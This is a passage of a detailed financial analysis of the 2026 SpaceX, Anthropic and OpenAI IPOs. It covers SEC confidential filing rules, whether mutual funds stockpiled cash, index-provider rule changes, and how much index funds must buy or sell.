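That is a reason not to read too much into OpenAI executives' vague answers about an IPO. Brockman's "ready in 2027" may reflect real uncertainty, but a lawyer would have advised him to say little even if the company had already picked a date.

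The law allows a short public notice under Rule 135, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used in June. Anthropic's notice named no bank or exchange. Rule 134 allows fuller announcements, but only after a company files a registration statement that meets the rule's conditions. When Anthropic filed publicly in October, its announcement named Nasdaq, the ticker symbol ANT and two of its banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

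Even the short notice could make the draft harder to keep confidential. SEC staff warn that a public statement about the offering may affect whether the SEC can withhold the draft from someone who requests it. OpenAI expected a leak anyway, so it probably thought it had little to lose by publishing the notice.

Large investors can hear much more. Since December 2019, Rule 163B has let any company, or a bank acting for it, talk privately to institutions to find out whether they might buy. Lawyers call this "testing the waters". The rule's text, in FindLaw's *Exemption from section 5(b)(1) and section 5(c) of the Act*, covers qualified institutional buyers, which generally own or invest at least $100 million in securities, and other institutions that count as accredited investors. Individuals don't qualify, even if they are rich.

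These meetings can take place months before the public S-1. The company doesn't have to file its slides with the SEC or tell anyone that a meeting happened. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the SEC to make companies file the material if they went ahead with the offering, so that investors could compare it with the prospectus. Most commenters disagreed, and the final rule requires no filing.

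Some safeguards apply to these meetings. The law treats what the company says in them as an offer, so buyers can sue over false or misleading statements. The SEC can ask to see the material. When it proposed the rule, the SEC also said the material must not conflict with important information in the registration statement. Three commenters objected, and one pointed out that a company could hardly ensure consistency with a document it had not yet filed.

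Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a listed company that gives important information to selected investors must also give it to the public. The rule normally does not apply before an IPO, because it covers only companies that have registered shares or must file regular reports. OpenAI could therefore describe its growth to a large mutual fund this winter and tell the public nothing until it publishes the S-1.

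It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has held such meetings. The advisers who doubted a $1 trillion valuation in June may have been repeating what institutions had told them, which would make their doubts stronger evidence about demand. Even so, an institution that expresses interest is not committed to buying shares.

### Who knows more than the public?

OpenAI and its lawyers, auditors and banks know what is in the draft, as do the SEC staff who review it. OpenAI's private investors have probably seen much of the same financial information. Institutions that get private meetings come next, followed by the clients of the underwriters' analysts.

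Even the better-informed people may not have a firm idea of the price. The Next Web's *SpaceX files S-1* reported that, before the roadshow began, SpaceX's valuation in the underwriters' conversations with analysts had risen from $1.5–1.75 trillion to a target above $2 trillion.

Individual investors, and fund managers who don't get meetings, know the least and depend on leaks. A leaked date deserves much more trust once the S-1 is public, because by then the banks are working to a timetable that many people know. When SpaceX filed publicly, Stocktwits' *SpaceX IPO Takes Off* repeated media reports of a roadshow as early as 4 June, pricing around 11 June and a first trade as soon as 12 June. All three dates proved correct. The September date for OpenAI, which leaked in the same week but before the company had finished its draft, proved wrong.

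Another problem with leaked accounts is that outsiders can't see the context for a figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer on AI, shows how much a public filing adds. Mowshowitz found commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power and a special class of share that lets the founders largely run the company. He also found that an $80 billion "loss" came from revaluing convertible notes as Anthropic's value rose, while the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Someone who had seen only the leaked loss would have thought Anthropic was in serious trouble.

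### Is the secrecy worth it?

Confidential review mainly lets a company correct its disclosure before competitors and journalists read it, abandon the IPO without publishing its accounts, and choose when to publish. Originally it also let a company keep the plan itself secret, but that is almost no use to a company as famous as OpenAI. News of SpaceX's filing, for example, came out within about two days of the date Renaissance Capital gives for it.

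Keeping its accounts private still gives OpenAI a big advantage. Since October, its executives have been able to read Anthropic's S-1, including Anthropic's spending commitments, while Anthropic can't read OpenAI's. OpenAI can also revise its draft after seeing which parts of Anthropic's filing worried investors.

Confidential filing hurts investors mainly by giving them less time to read a company's S-1. Under the old procedure, they could have begun studying SpaceX's about ten weeks before its shares traded, but they got only a little over three weeks. They would also have had OpenAI's S-1 since June. An early public draft would have contained mistakes, but it would have settled some of the arguments outsiders are still having about OpenAI's commitments.

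Supporters argue that confidential review brings more companies to the stock market, and some evidence supports this. *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (Dambra, Field and Gustafson, 2015) estimates that the law led to 21 more IPOs a year, an increase of about 25%, after controlling for market conditions. The increase was largest among companies that can lose a lot when competitors see their plans, such as biotech and pharmaceutical firms, which suggests that secrecy may have helped.

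Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, found no fall in legal, accounting or underwriting fees for emerging growth companies. They found more underpricing, meaning that share prices rose further above the offer price when trading began.

Neither result applies directly to OpenAI. The JOBS Act introduced confidential review together with private investor meetings and reduced disclosure, so their effects are hard to separate in a study of the whole law. Reduced disclosure is the more obvious cause of underpricing, since buyers who know less want a lower price, but OpenAI won't be allowed to disclose less. The 2017 change would be a better test of confidential review because it gave larger companies that review without the other concessions.

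Confidential review could still affect OpenAI's price by leaving buyers less time to study a complicated company. If buyers' uncertainty led OpenAI to price its shares 5% lower in a sale that would otherwise raise $60 billion, it would raise $3 billion less. OpenAI could avoid some of that loss by publishing its S-1 well before the 15-day deadline.

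## Did funds stockpile cash for these IPOs?

The claim that funds were getting cash ready rests largely on one Reuters story from 27 May 2026. In it, Sen wrote that large mutual funds and index funds were "starting to set aside more cash", but did not name any of the funds or give an amount.

Sen quoted two notes that banks had sent to clients. On 22 May, John Flood of Goldman Sachs wrote that investors were paying more attention to the coming IPOs, and that US stock funds had raised their cash before each of the four largest IPOs of the past few decades. On 26 May, Deutsche Bank analysts wrote that investors were still able and willing to buy shares, helped by large household savings.

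Flood did not say in either quotation that funds had begun to build up cash in May 2026. Flood described what investors were thinking about and what funds had done years earlier. Sen may have heard the claim from fund managers or read it elsewhere in the notes, but the story gives no source for it. The claim is especially doubtful for index funds, because Flood said only that they might have to sell other shares, and an index fund that holds cash stops matching its index.

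### Why not just keep some cash ready?

Most active stock funds keep nearly all their money in shares. For example, a $10 billion fund might hold 1.4%, or $140 million, in cash. If its managers used that cash to buy $100 million of shares in an IPO, they would have only $40 million left to pay investors who leave the fund. To avoid using the cash, they would have to sell other shares or use new money from investors.

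Most mutual funds had no new money coming in. Investors withdrew a net $110 billion from US equity mutual funds in May and $105 billion in June, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Trends in Mutual Fund Investing* (2026), a monthly release from the fund industry's trade association. Net withdrawals for the first half of the year totaled $483 billion.

These figures exclude exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange, and some of those were growing. Active ETFs had taken in $95 billion by about 20 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs has a stark message on mutual funds and the Mag 7* (2026), which describes another Goldman note. So an ETF manager might have had new money to invest in SpaceX, while the typical mutual fund manager was selling shares to pay departing investors.

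Holding cash also hurts a fund's returns when stocks rise. In April 2026, the assets of US equity mutual funds grew by 9%, even though investors were withdrawing money. A fund that held an extra 1% of its assets in cash that month would have returned nearly 0.1 percentage points less. That is a lot for one month, and few managers had strong enough returns to absorb it. Goldman's analysts found that only 29% of large-cap mutual funds were beating their benchmarks this year, compared with 37% in a typical year.

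The cost of holding cash matters most when nobody knows the date of the IPO. Suppose the managers of the $10 billion fund wanted $50 million of OpenAI shares and set aside the full amount in May 2026, and the IPO came a year later. If stocks returned 10% over that year and cash earned 4%, the wait would cost the fund $3 million. If the banks then filled a quarter of the order and the price rose 20% on the first day, the fund would gain $2.5 million, leaving it $500,000 worse off than if it had ignored the IPO. Holding the cash for only one month would have cost about $250,000.

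Managers can avoid some of this cost by buying stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the market.

### Visa, General Motors, Meta and Alibaba

Flood's four cases are Visa (2008), General Motors (2010), Facebook, now Meta (2012), and Alibaba (2014). Mutual funds' cash rose by a median of 3% in the month before the IPO and fell by 2% afterwards, according to *Institutional Insights*, the online broker Tickmill's summary of the Goldman note.

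Tickmill's summary is second-hand, but parts of it match other sources. Sen quotes Flood on the same four IPOs, and the Miami Herald gives the same figure for funds' recent cash. Goldman's public comments add little. In Goldman Sachs' *What the IPO boom means for the US equity outlook* (2026), a podcast recorded on 22 June, chief US equity strategist Ben Snider discussed at length whether the market could absorb so many new shares. He mentioned mutual funds only in passing, as another group of possible buyers, and didn't mention them building up cash.

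Cash rose before the sale and fell after it, as one would expect if funds were saving for an IPO. Nervousness among managers would not by itself explain why it fell just then.

But four IPOs is a very small sample. If fund cash rises in half of all months, it will rise before all four by chance one time in sixteen. The real chance is probably higher, because the dollar amount of cash tends to grow as funds grow. To show that IPOs made a difference, Goldman would have to compare the months before them with ordinary months, and Tickmill reports no such comparison.

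Other events also affected cash in those months. Visa set its offer price on 18 March 2008, two days after the investment bank Bear Stearns agreed to an emergency sale. A manager could easily have held extra cash that month for reasons unrelated to Visa. With only four cases, one or two like this can move the median a lot.

The earlier IPOs were large enough to compare fairly with SpaceX's. Each raised about 0.15% of the value of the S&P 500 at the time, equivalent to about $100 billion today. SpaceX raised $75 billion, or roughly 0.11%, before the underwriters used their option to buy more shares. The Deutsche Bank analysts had put the largest expected IPO at a little over 0.1% of the index's value. If funds had behaved as before, the build-up for SpaceX should have been no bigger than the earlier ones.

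But those four IPOs came years apart, while managers in May 2026 expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to go public within months of each other. Index funds have also overtaken active funds since then, and at the end of June they held 64% of the money in US funds that invest in domestic stocks, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). These differences make it hard to predict 2026 from the earlier cases with much confidence.

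### A $5 billion build-up for a $75 billion sale

Mutual funds did not appear to be stockpiling cash when Flood wrote his note. They held about $181 billion in cash, or 1.4% of their assets, according to Tickmill. That percentage was lower than it had been about 95% of the time over the past 20 years. The dollar amount was around the middle of its range for recent years because the funds have grown.

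The 1.4% figure was also about two months old. The Miami Herald dates it to the end of March, before SpaceX or OpenAI had filed publicly. It had risen since the start of the year, but Goldman's analysts linked the rise to geopolitical uncertainty.

If funds' cash rose by 3% from $181 billion, they would add about $5.4 billion, or 7% of the $75 billion SpaceX raised. If they then spent 2% of their cash, that would be about $3.7 billion.

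This assumes that the 3% is a relative change, which is almost certainly right. An increase of three percentage points would take cash from 1.4% of assets to 4.4%. The funds' $181 billion in cash is 1.4% of about $12.9 trillion, so three points would be nearly $390 billion, more than twice all the cash they had. No manager needs that much for an IPO, and Tickmill calls the historical effect "modest".

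Goldman's $12.9 trillion appears to cover all US mutual funds that invest in domestic stocks, including index funds. Those funds held $12.0 trillion at the end of March and $13.2 trillion at the end of April. Active funds alone therefore probably had a good deal less than $181 billion in cash.

Tickmill takes the low cash level to mean that funds had room to build up more cash. It could equally mean that managers dislike holding cash and would rather sell shares when they need money. Active US funds and ETFs that invest in domestic stocks held $8.6 trillion at the end of June. Buying a third of SpaceX's $75 billion offering would have required $25 billion, or 0.3% of their assets, which they could have raised by trimming a few large holdings.

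Managers also receive cash when companies buy back their own shares. Snider expected US companies to spend more than $1 trillion on buybacks in 2026. A fund that sells shares in a buyback can put the money into an IPO without stockpiling cash first.

### Fund cash before and after SpaceX

The Investment Company Institute publishes a monthly liquidity ratio for equity mutual funds, which is their liquid assets as a percentage of total assets. It includes funds that invest abroad, so it is somewhat higher than Goldman's figure. The table combines the June release with the April edition of the institute's *Trends in Mutual Fund Investing* (2026). The dollar amounts of liquid assets are the ratio multiplied by total assets.

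| End of month, 2026 | Equity fund assets | Liquidity ratio | Liquid assets | Net withdrawals in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $15.7 trillion | 1.8% | about $283 billion | $50 billion |
| April | $17.1 trillion | 1.7% | about $292 billion | $69 billion |
| May | $17.8 trillion | 1.6% | about $285 billion | $110 billion |
| June | $17.8 trillion | 1.6% | about $284 billion | $105 billion |

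Funds had about as much cash at the end of May, just after Sen's story, as at the end of March. Their ratio of cash to assets fell mostly because stock prices rose. A 9% rise in assets, as in April, lowers a ratio of 1.8% to about 1.65% if the amount of cash stays the same.

Equity fund assets fell by 6.4% in March, according to the March edition of the Investment Company Institute's *Trends in Mutual Fund Investing* (2026). A fall of that size raises the ratio of cash to assets from 1.7% to 1.8% even if funds add no cash. This may explain some of the increase that Goldman's analysts saw early in the year.

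These figures can rule out a large stockpile but not a small one. The institute rounds the ratio to a tenth of a percentage point, which can create an error of up to $9 billion on assets of nearly $18 trillion. Cash could therefore have risen by as much as $19 billion between the end of March and the end of May, or fallen by as much as $15 billion. Rounding could easily hide a 3% build-up, which on this measure would be about $8.5 billion.

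Buyers paid for their SpaceX shares on 15 June, so a fund could also have raised cash in early June and spent it before the end of the month without affecting the table. But Sen described funds that had already started raising cash by 27 May, and the end-of-May figure is a fair test of that.

Funds also needed much of this cash to cover withdrawals. At May's pace of withdrawals, $285 billion would last less than three months if managers sold no shares.

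BNY, a bank that holds securities for large institutions, has broader data on its clients' cash. In the week SpaceX listed, BNY's *Momentum, valuations and the IPO test* reported that institutions' cash was falling and close to its ten-year average. BNY attributed the fall to clients buying shares after prices dipped. Payments for SpaceX shares can't explain it, because BNY publishes this series on Fridays and the sale didn't close until the following Monday. If institutions had been saving for SpaceX, their cash should have been near a peak that week.

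### Was it for IPOs, or out of caution?

Funds don't report what their cash is for, so outsiders have to guess. Cash saved for an IPO should build up shortly before the sale and fall soon after, even when managers are otherwise happy to own stocks. Managers who are worried about the market hold more cash whether or not an IPO is coming.

High share prices can also raise both cash holdings and the number of IPOs. BNY notes that institutions tend to hold more cash when stocks are expensive, partly to protect against a fall. Companies also prefer to sell shares when prices are high. An analyst who saw high cash before a wave of IPOs could therefore wrongly conclude that investors were saving for them.

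Fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey were extremely optimistic in July, a month after SpaceX listed, according to *Das sagt der neue BofA-Fondsmanager-Survey* (2026). In August they held 3.5% of their assets in cash, the sixth-lowest level on record, and their stock holdings were the highest since November 2021. The August figures come from 金融界's *美银8月基金经理调查，股票配置升至近五年最高，空头几近绝迹* (2026), which the Chinese financial site labels as AI-generated, so they should be treated with some caution.

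*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that cash had risen to 3.9% by October and fell back to 3.6% in November, a level the bank called "uber-low". John (2026) reports in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* that this was the lowest level in three months, which fits the August figure.

The rise in cash between August and October may reflect falling optimism rather than saving for Anthropic's IPO. The survey's sentiment indicator fell from 8.0 to 7.0 in September, according to *BofA Fondsmanager-Survey* (2026). The November survey came out on the 17th, in the week Anthropic priced its IPO, so managers answered before anyone had to pay for the shares, and any cash saved for Anthropic should still have been in their funds.

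These changes are small, and a move of 0.3 percentage points could partly reflect who replied to the survey. Bank of America received answers from 203 managers in August and 169 in November. The November group managed $461 billion, so a 3.6% cash level would mean they held only about $17 billion in cash.

Managers also cut their technology holdings in November by the most in any month since June 2006. The share who held more technology than their benchmark, minus the share who held less, fell from 37% to 12%. Their other answers suggest they were worried about AI spending rather than making room for Anthropic. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. They had also moved some money towards bonds, which makes it less likely that they were preparing to buy an AI stock.

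### Household cash

The Deutsche Bank analysts focused more on households, citing "huge household cash balances accumulated during the pandemic" as support for buying stocks. This suggests that individuals could afford the new shares with money they already had before May, but it doesn't imply that they were saving for them.

If individuals got the reported 20% to 30% of SpaceX's offering, they paid roughly $17 billion to $26 billion, including shares from the underwriters' option. That is far less than the total in money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many people use much like savings accounts. These funds held a record $7.92 trillion on 17 June, according to the Investment Company Institute's *ICI Data Show Money Market Fund Assets at Record High* (2026). One percent of that would have paid for SpaceX's whole $75 billion offering.

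However, companies and institutions own much of the $7.92 trillion, and households keep some of their share for emergencies. BNY also warns against judging spare cash by its dollar amount alone, because the value of stocks has grown too.

Money market funds took in $144 billion in May, but much of that probably replaced the $114 billion that flowed out in April, when many Americans pay their taxes, rather than adding to a stockpile for the IPOs.

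The SpaceX IPO may explain some of the June withdrawals from money market funds for individuals, but the figures don't show how much. Investors took out $13.6 billion that month, not much less than individuals paid for SpaceX shares. But they also took out $49 billion in April, when there was no IPO as large as SpaceX's, and $8.9 billion in July, according to Crane Data (2026), a publisher that tracks these funds.

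Total money market assets were still rising when buyers paid for their SpaceX shares, growing by $39.7 billion in the week to 17 June. Buyers could have drawn on their money market savings without reducing the total, because SpaceX could put the cash it received straight into a money market fund. Funds for institutions, a group that includes companies, took in $76 billion in June.

Money market fund assets have kept growing, from $7.98 trillion on 2 September (Investment Company Institute, *Money Market Fund Assets Continue Record-Breaking Growth*, 2026) to $8.08 trillion on 2 December (EconoTimes, *Money Market Fund Assets Rise $96.74 Billion to $8.08 Trillion*, 2026). Institutions supplied nearly all of the latest weekly increase.

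Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said in early June that there was "plenty of liquidity in the system" for SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, as long as the world stayed as optimistic as it was. Quartz reported that Goldman had the top underwriting role at SpaceX and was competing for the same role at the other two, so he had reason to be encouraging. He was probably right about the cash, but continued optimism matters more for OpenAI, whose private funding round fell well short of its target in the autumn even though money market funds held around $8 trillion.

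## What must index funds sell to make room?

An index fund tries to match its index, so its manager has no reason to save cash for an IPO, as an active manager might. The manager waits until the company is about to join the index, then tries to buy the shares at the price at which the index adds them, normally the last closing price before the change takes effect.

A Nasdaq-100 fund has to sell a little of every other stock it holds to buy a new one, because all its money is already invested. Dave Nadig, a longtime analyst of exchange-traded funds, explained this on a podcast in May, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX IPO Will Force Index Funds to Buy $7 Billion* (2026). The fund can sell and buy on the same day, and because the trades settle together, it doesn't need to stockpile cash.

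SpaceX first traded on 12 June, but Quartz (2026) reported that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 would begin buying only after the close on 6 July. When SpaceX joined the Russell indexes at the end of June, traders exchanged about $19 billion of its shares in one day, almost half of it in the final minutes, according to Euronext. Index funds and the traders who sell to them typically rush to trade at the close.

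Sen reported in May that index funds were preparing to sell, but they could not usefully begin then. Nobody knew the entry dates yet, and S&P had not decided whether to change its rules.

### Which indexes changed their rules?

Several index providers rewrote their entry rules in the spring of 2026, when they expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to list at huge valuations with small floats.

The Nasdaq-100's rules changed the most. Under rules that took effect on 1 May, Nasdaq (2026) compares a newly listed company's full market capitalization with those of the index's members at the end of the company's seventh trading day. If the company ranks in the top 40, Nasdaq normally announces its entry after the tenth day and adds it after the fifteenth. Nasdaq also dropped its 10% minimum for free float, but a company still has to list on a Nasdaq exchange.

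The wait to join the Nasdaq-100 can be longer when a scheduled reshuffle falls in the same month. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is 10 December, but it will join the index during the annual reshuffle on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

The Russell indexes used to add new companies once a quarter. FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026), published on 26 May, lets the largest ones in after five trading days. The public must still hold at least 5% of the shares and 5% of the votes, but a company that falls short because of lockups can enter if their expiry will bring it above 5% within 12 months. SpaceX may have needed that allowance, since its initial float was about 4.2%.

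Since 2017, the CRSP indexes, which Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund follows, have added eligible IPOs on the fifth trading day. In April, CRSP changed its float test so that large companies can qualify on the dollar value of their float even if the percentage is low, according to Morningstar's *The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes* (2026).

MSCI, which has had a fast track for large IPOs since 2007, made no changes. Its *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) puts the US thresholds in May at about $26 billion of total value and $13 billion of float.

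The S&P 500 was the most important index not to relax its entry rules. On 30 April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed cutting the waiting period from 12 months to six and waiving the 10% float minimum for the largest companies, along with an exception to the profit test. On 4 June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three proposals, reasoning that size alone should not exempt a company. It did relax the float rule for its broader indexes, such as the S&P Total Market Index, from 8 June.

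| Index | Earliest normal entry | Free float | Profit required? | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | No minimum | No | Yes, 1 May |
| Russell 1000 | After 5 trading days | 5%, with an allowance for lockups | No | Yes, 26 May |
| CRSP US Total Market | After 5 trading days | Percentage or dollar value | No | Yes, April |
| MSCI USA | After 10 trading days | About $13 billion | No | No |
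| S&P Total Market | Five business days after S&P's announcement | 10%, or a large enough dollar value | No | Yes, 8 June |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months | 10% | Yes, in the latest quarter and over the last four combined | No, proposals rejected |

OpenAI could enter most of these indexes within weeks while still losing money. If it sold $60 billion of shares at a $1 trillion valuation, its float would be 6%, enough for Russell and far above MSCI's threshold. For the S&P Total Market Index, the float must be worth at least a tenth of the index's 100th-largest company. OpenAI's $60 billion float would pass unless that company were worth more than $600 billion. OpenAI could also join the Nasdaq-100 if it listed on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange.

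OpenAI could not join the S&P 500. A 6% float is too small, the 12-month wait would last until at least 2028, and the company would need a profit under standard accounting rules. Rolfes estimates that it will not break even, including model training costs, until about 2030. Kiplinger's *Invested in Index Funds?* noted that SpaceX had the same problems in June, including a first-quarter loss of $4.3 billion.

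### How much would index funds have to sell?

Most of these indexes weight companies by the value of the shares the public can buy. The formula is:

weight = (share price × number of shares × free float) ÷ (the same product added up for every company in the index)

Goldman's analysts used the example of a $1 trillion company with a 10% float, as summarized by Tickmill. Its float-adjusted value would be $100 billion. Goldman's note equates about $100 billion with 15 basis points of the S&P 500, which puts the whole index at about $67 trillion. The company's weight would therefore be about 0.15%. Goldman described the weight as "less than 0.5%", an upper limit about three times that figure.

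Morgan (2026), a portfolio manager at State Street, gets a similar answer in *Mega-cap IPOs*, putting OpenAI's weight in the S&P 500 at 0.16% based on its $852 billion valuation and a 10% float.

For a saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund, the manager would sell about $15 of other shares to buy $15 of the new one. The total across all index funds depends on how much of the market they own. Suppose they own 20% of every company in the index. For comparison, the Investment Company Institute's figures for June imply that US index funds held about $15 trillion of domestic stocks, equal to about 23% of the S&P 500's value, though some of that money is in smaller companies.

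The funds would then need 20% of the new company's $100 billion float, or $20 billion. To pay for it, they would sell $20 billion of other shares, or 3 basis points of the $67 trillion market. They would sell about $900 million of a company worth $3 trillion. Goldman estimated the sales at no more than 5 basis points, and less than 5% of the shares' average daily trading. The funds would have to own a third of the market to reach 5 basis points, so that ceiling looks reasonable.

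The same calculation with a larger float gives a less comfortable answer:

| Free float of a $1 trillion company | Weight in the S&P 500 | Index funds' purchases | Sales as a share of other companies' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% | $20 billion | 3 basis points |
| 25% | 0.37% | $50 billion | 7 basis points |
| 80% | 1.2% | about $160 billion | 24 basis points |

At an 80% float, the sales would be nearly five times Goldman's ceiling. They would be spread out over time, because the float grows as lockups end and insiders sell. S&P can also split a large increase into several steps, which most of the people it consulted favored. Morningstar's analysis of the CRSP indexes also concludes that the end of a lockup will move more index fund money than the first entry into the indexes.

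Morgan estimated in April that SpaceX, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and Stripe would together make up 7.3% of the S&P 500 if all their shares were available, but less than 0.5% at the floats she expected. Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion at the time and is now about four times that.

An OpenAI IPO in 2027 would not directly cause any of this selling, because the S&P 500 would not admit the company. Goldman's note came out while the rule change was still a proposal. Funds that track the other indexes would sell smaller amounts in the first weeks, and S&P 500 funds might have to sell years later, perhaps when OpenAI's float is much larger.

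### Nasdaq counts the float three times

The Nasdaq-100 uses a different formula, which gives more weight to companies with a small float. It normally counts all of a company's listed shares, including those insiders hold, but since May it has capped the count at three times the free float. If OpenAI were valued at $1 trillion with a 6% float, the index would count 18% of its shares, or $180 billion, instead of $60 billion, assuming all its shares were in the listed class.

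Once a company's float reaches a third, all its listed shares count toward its weight, so further sales by insiders don't increase it. Nasdaq-100 funds would therefore do more of their buying early, when few shares are available.

Before SpaceX listed, the investment consulting firm Callan expected it to start at about 0.11% to 0.12% of a total-market fund and considerably more of a Nasdaq-100 fund. SpaceX's weight in the Nasdaq-100 was 1.34% when it joined on 7 July, according to data from the financial information company LSEG reported in Al Jazeera's *SpaceX shares slide as it joins the tech-heavy Nasdaq-100* (2026).

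How much the funds bought is less clear. JPMorgan forecast $4.3 billion, which International Business Times later treated as the amount bought. But Quartz (2026) reported that more than 200 products with about $800 billion follow the index, and a 1.34% weight would imply purchases of about $10.7 billion. In May, Nadig guessed about $7 billion. JPMorgan may have expected a lower weight, since Quartz gave a projection below 1% only a week before entry. Some of the products may also follow the index through derivatives and hold no shares. The estimates differ too much to rely heavily on any one of them.

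Estimates of fund buying when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 also differ by a factor of two. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) repeats estimates of about $6 billion, three-quarters of it from the Invesco QQQ fund. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion.

SpaceX's entry into the Nasdaq-100 got most of the attention, but other index funds had already bought billions of dollars of its shares. The funds listed in Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing* (2026) held about $6.2 billion on 30 June, a week before SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100. The Total Stock Market fund held $3.2 billion of that, only 0.14% of its assets. SpaceX had its largest weight, 2.4%, in a fund for communications companies. It counts as one because of its Starlink internet service.

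Vanguard's Extended Market fund, which follows an index of US stocks outside the S&P 500, held 1.2% of its assets in SpaceX. SpaceX is one of its larger holdings only because S&P kept the rules that exclude the company from the S&P 500. If SpaceX joins the S&P 500, the fund will have to sell all its SpaceX shares just as S&P 500 funds are buying them.

### Does joining an index still raise a share price?

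SpaceX shares fell 5.4% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq-100. Al Jazeera linked the fall to a wider slide in technology stocks. The index funds had bought at the previous day's close, so they took the loss. The shares had closed near $153 on 25 June, about 13% above the offer price. In his note of 13 July, Rolfes described them as roughly level with their first-day close. If the funds' purchases raised the price, the effect was too small or too brief to stand out.

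One company in a bad week for its sector is poor evidence, but researchers have studied hundreds of additions to the S&P 500. *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (Shleifer, 1986) found that stocks rose by nearly 3% when S&P announced their addition. The announcement contains little news about the business, so index funds' demand for shares was a plausible cause.

The effect later grew and then mostly disappeared. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) found an average gain of more than 7% in the 1990s and less than 1% in the 2010s, even though index funds had become much larger. One reason is that traders learned to predict additions and have shares ready to sell. Another is that many new S&P 500 members move up from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell the shares that S&P 500 funds need.

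The second reason does not apply to a newly listed company, because index funds that follow other benchmarks may already own it but have no reason to sell. SpaceX's float was also small, so purchases of $4 billion to $11 billion would have been about 4% to 11% of the shares available to the public. But fast entry is easy to predict. Anyone could work out from Nasdaq's published rules that SpaceX would join after the close on 6 July. A price effect close to the recent S&P 500 average therefore seems more likely than one as large as in the 1990s, but the research does not cover very large IPOs with tiny floats.

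### Do savers have to buy at an untested price?

Parekh compares index fund investors to geese force-fed to make foie gras. He objects that the funds must buy within weeks, whatever the price, when companies once had to wait much longer and build up a record. Traders Union's *Nasdaq-100 quarterly rebalance adds CoreWeave, Rocket Lab* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a similar concern about retirement savers before SpaceX's entry.

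SpaceX gives this complaint some support. It entered the CRSP indexes around 18 June, its fifth trading day, when its market capitalization was $2.4 trillion, according to Morningstar. That was about $185 a share, and a week later the shares closed near $153, about 17% lower. Yoshimoto and McCarthy argue in FTSE Russell's *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* that waiting until after the fifth day should help with volatility just after an IPO, but five days was not long enough for SpaceX.

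But each saver lost very little. Someone with $10,000 in Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund had roughly $16 in SpaceX at the entry price and lost about $3 of it that week.

A short wait can also help savers. Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 offer price on 25 November, their fifth trading day. A fund that bought then had gained more than 45% by 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04. Nasdaq-100 funds, which have to wait until just before 21 December, may well pay much more. Two companies are too few to show whether fast entry is better on average, but they do show that a longer wait is not always safer.

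Index providers defend faster entry mainly by arguing that an index should reflect the market people can invest in. Leaving a $2 trillion company out of a total-market fund amounts to a bet against it, even if nobody intends one. Vanguard calls faster entry "positive for investors" for this reason. FTSE Russell reported broad support among the investors and banks it consulted, though some thought its quarterly additions were frequent enough.

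This is a good argument for total-market funds, whose investors have chosen to own the whole market. Float weighting also keeps the funds' purchases in proportion to the shares available to trade. The argument is weaker for the Nasdaq-100, which has never represented the whole market because it excludes financial companies and companies listed on other exchanges.

Critics also question the timing. Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) describes the company's April change to the CRSP rules as "principles-based, not event-driven". The change may have been sensible, but Morningstar's explanation in May named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their expected IPOs clearly had something to do with it. Morgan warns more generally that rule changes made quickly, or under a company's influence, can damage an index's integrity.

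Nasdaq is in the most awkward position because it runs both the index and the exchange. SpaceX had lobbied for faster entry, and a place in the Nasdaq-100 has persuaded some companies to move their listings to Nasdaq, according to MarketWatch. Nasdaq's new cap is stricter than its rule for most members, which counts every share. But its old 10% minimum would have kept SpaceX out of the index, and the new formula has funds buy as if three times as many of its shares were available.

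## Do very large IPOs push other shares down?

Index funds sell only a tiny part of their other holdings to buy a newly listed company. The larger worry is that IPOs as big as SpaceX's and OpenAI's could lower prices across the whole stock market. In June 2026, Andrew Ross Sorkin of the New York Times asked whether there was "enough investor capacity" for three giant IPOs in quick succession, according to The Week's *OpenAI: third player lucky as the race gets under way?* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just raised $85 billion.

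The argument is that investors need cash to buy the new shares and have little to spare, so they sell other shares to raise it. Other investors will buy those shares only at a lower price, and if the IPO is big enough, the whole market falls.

Mutual funds hold very little cash, so many of them probably have to sell other shares to buy into a very large IPO. But selling shares doesn't use up money. If a fund sells Nvidia shares to buy Anthropic's, whoever buys the Nvidia shares hands over cash, the fund passes it to Anthropic, and Anthropic puts it in a bank or spends it. Investors as a group now own more shares than before. If they aren't willing to hold the extra shares at the old prices, prices have to fall until they are.

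### $1.6 trillion a year to reinvest

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, thinks the US market can absorb them easily. In Goldman Sachs' July podcast *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), he said that listed US companies pay about $600 billion a year in dividends and have been buying back about $1 trillion of their own shares. Shareholders therefore receive about $1.6 trillion a year that they need to put somewhere.

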